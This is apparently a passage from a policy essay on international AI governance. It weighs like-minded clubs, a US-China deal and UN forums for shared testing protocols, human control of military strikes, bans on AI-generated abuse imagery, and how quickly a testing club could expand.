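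A technical track can include China even if China doesn't join the club. But a good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent describes in some detail what useful help would be, and neither the American nor the Chinese government will want to give that to the other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rivals may be able to work together on shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI systems. The two governments could therefore agree on how many attempts a tester should give a model, which tools it should have and how to report the score, while keeping the questions secret. If Bessent's "best practices" cover these things, Chinese and American results would at least be comparable when somebody wants to negotiate a common rule.

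### Banning a class of uses

A ban on letting AI start a major military action depends on the states whose forces face each other. If one side's machines can choose and strike a target in seconds, the other side may lose if it waits for a human decision. China and the United States are therefore a sensible pair to begin with, and Russia would have to join soon after.

Outside observers can't tell from a missile whether an officer or a program picked its target. Even an honest government could satisfy Bessent's wording with an officer who approves a hundred recommendations an hour and never rejects one. A stricter text would specify what the human must know, how much time they must have to decide, and whether they can refuse. It could also require each side to record who approved an attack, although neither would let the other read those records during a crisis.

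In the joint declaration with Putin, the three presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. That dialogue may offer a way to address human control of nuclear launches without creating a new institution. The United States and China have already accepted the principle, and adding Russia would cover the three largest arsenals. None of the three governments has said it plans to raise the subject.

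A universal forum suits a ban on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, because nearly every government already accepts the rule and negotiating the text among 193 countries would weaken it little. Anybody with a good graphics card can break the ban, so police need partners in as many countries as possible. But a country that fails to enforce it doesn't give its neighbours a reason to drop their own bans. Inspectors can at least check companies by prompting their products for forbidden material under controlled conditions.

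A norm on mass surveillance falls between the two. As with the human rights treaties, the best start is a text open to every state, because local campaigners can cite their government's signature even if signing changes nothing by itself.

### What critics say about each route

A club of like-minded states would leave out China, so Chinese developers could ignore its testing standard, and Beijing could tell WAICO's members that the West was again writing rules for others. Supporters can reply that the club could set its conditions in advance, as the landmine treaty did, and admit any country that met them, including China, regardless of politics. It is unclear whether American officials would certify a Chinese regulator that met the conditions, but their decision would show whether the club was about safety.

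A deal between the two largest powers worries nearly everyone else. They could agree to police other countries' AI and exempt their own, much as the nuclear powers did in 1968. Their promises would also depend on one relationship, which a clash over Taiwan could quickly end. Much depends on what they promise, though. If Washington and Beijing promise only to warn each other and restrain their own forces, other states lose nothing. The two powers could then open the text to amendment, as the superpowers did with their identical drafts in Geneva. A narrow agreement between rivals is most useful when relations are bad, which is also when they have most reason to keep it, although the unanswered call of 2023 suggests they won't always recognize this.

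Critics of a universal forum can point out that the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI, so any text it accepts will be mild. Supporters can answer that some mild norms are useful, such as the promise to give early warning of nuclear accidents, which didn't require any state to give up a reactor. They can also point out that a universal body sets aviation safety standards, while much of the enforcement comes from large markets. An AI standard from the UN system could gain force in the same way if the US government allowed it to be written.

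Parallel tracks have two drawbacks. First, governments can pick the weakest forum and cite it against the others, as airlines did with CORSIA. Second, attending every forum is expensive. A small country that wants to follow AI governance now has to cover the UN Dialogue, the summits, UNESCO, the Friends Group and perhaps WAICO, often with a handful of officials who also handle telecoms. The best answer to the first problem is a clause that lets states go further than the common text, like the one in the Montreal Protocol. Shared definitions and test protocols also make it easier to see when one forum's rule is weaker than another's. The second problem has no cheap answer, though a lasting secretariat for the summits would help a little, as would money for travel and staff.

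### Is there time to widen a club gradually?

The argument from speed is that any strategy that starts with a few states and expands is too slow. Even the Montreal Protocol, the great success of this approach, took 22 years to include every UN member. If a model trained in the next two or three years could cause a catastrophe, universal membership by 2045 would come too late. On this view, the states that matter should agree on a strict rule at once and impose it on everyone else.

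The premise about AI progress is strong, but the conclusion depends on an assumption about how many states have to join. A frontier testing norm has to reach the next country that can build a frontier model before that country builds one, but it can reach the rest of the world more slowly. Suppose a dangerous new capability appears first at a developer inside the club, and a developer outside can reproduce it nine months later. The club then has nine months to bring in one government. If that takes three years, the rule covers every developer with the capability for the first nine months, and after that only the more careful ones. How many other states sign in the meantime makes almost no difference.

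This makes the problem smaller but more awkward, because the government in question is currently most likely to be China's. Critics of haste have their strongest argument here. A club that rushes will gain a few months, but it will write its rule without China and be tempted to enforce it with chip controls and import bans because persuasion takes too long. China already has its own developers and, in WAICO, its own organisation. If the ministries and companies of WAICO's members build on Chinese models and adopt Chinese tests, they will have invested money in a rival system and grown used to it, and merging it with the club's system will get harder each year.

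Which danger is greater depends on how far behind the outsiders are and how much they would change their behaviour if asked without pressure. Neither is known precisely. The September agreement is weak evidence that asking can work quickly, since the two governments made their announcements six days after Bessent's proposal in Manhattan. The rule itself took longer, and ten weeks after the announcements nobody had published what counts as an incident.

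Moving quickly is least risky when it doesn't disadvantage outsiders. The United States and China could publish a reporting scale next month and invite others to use it, and no country would have reason to create a rival. A testing rule with penalties is riskier to rush. Its founders could reduce the risk by giving it a fixed term, say three years, after which it lapses unless all the states that have joined by then agree to renew it. Newcomers would then have the kind of leverage that states without nuclear weapons gave up in 1995, when they agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. The drawback is that one reluctant newcomer could end the rule by refusing to renew it.
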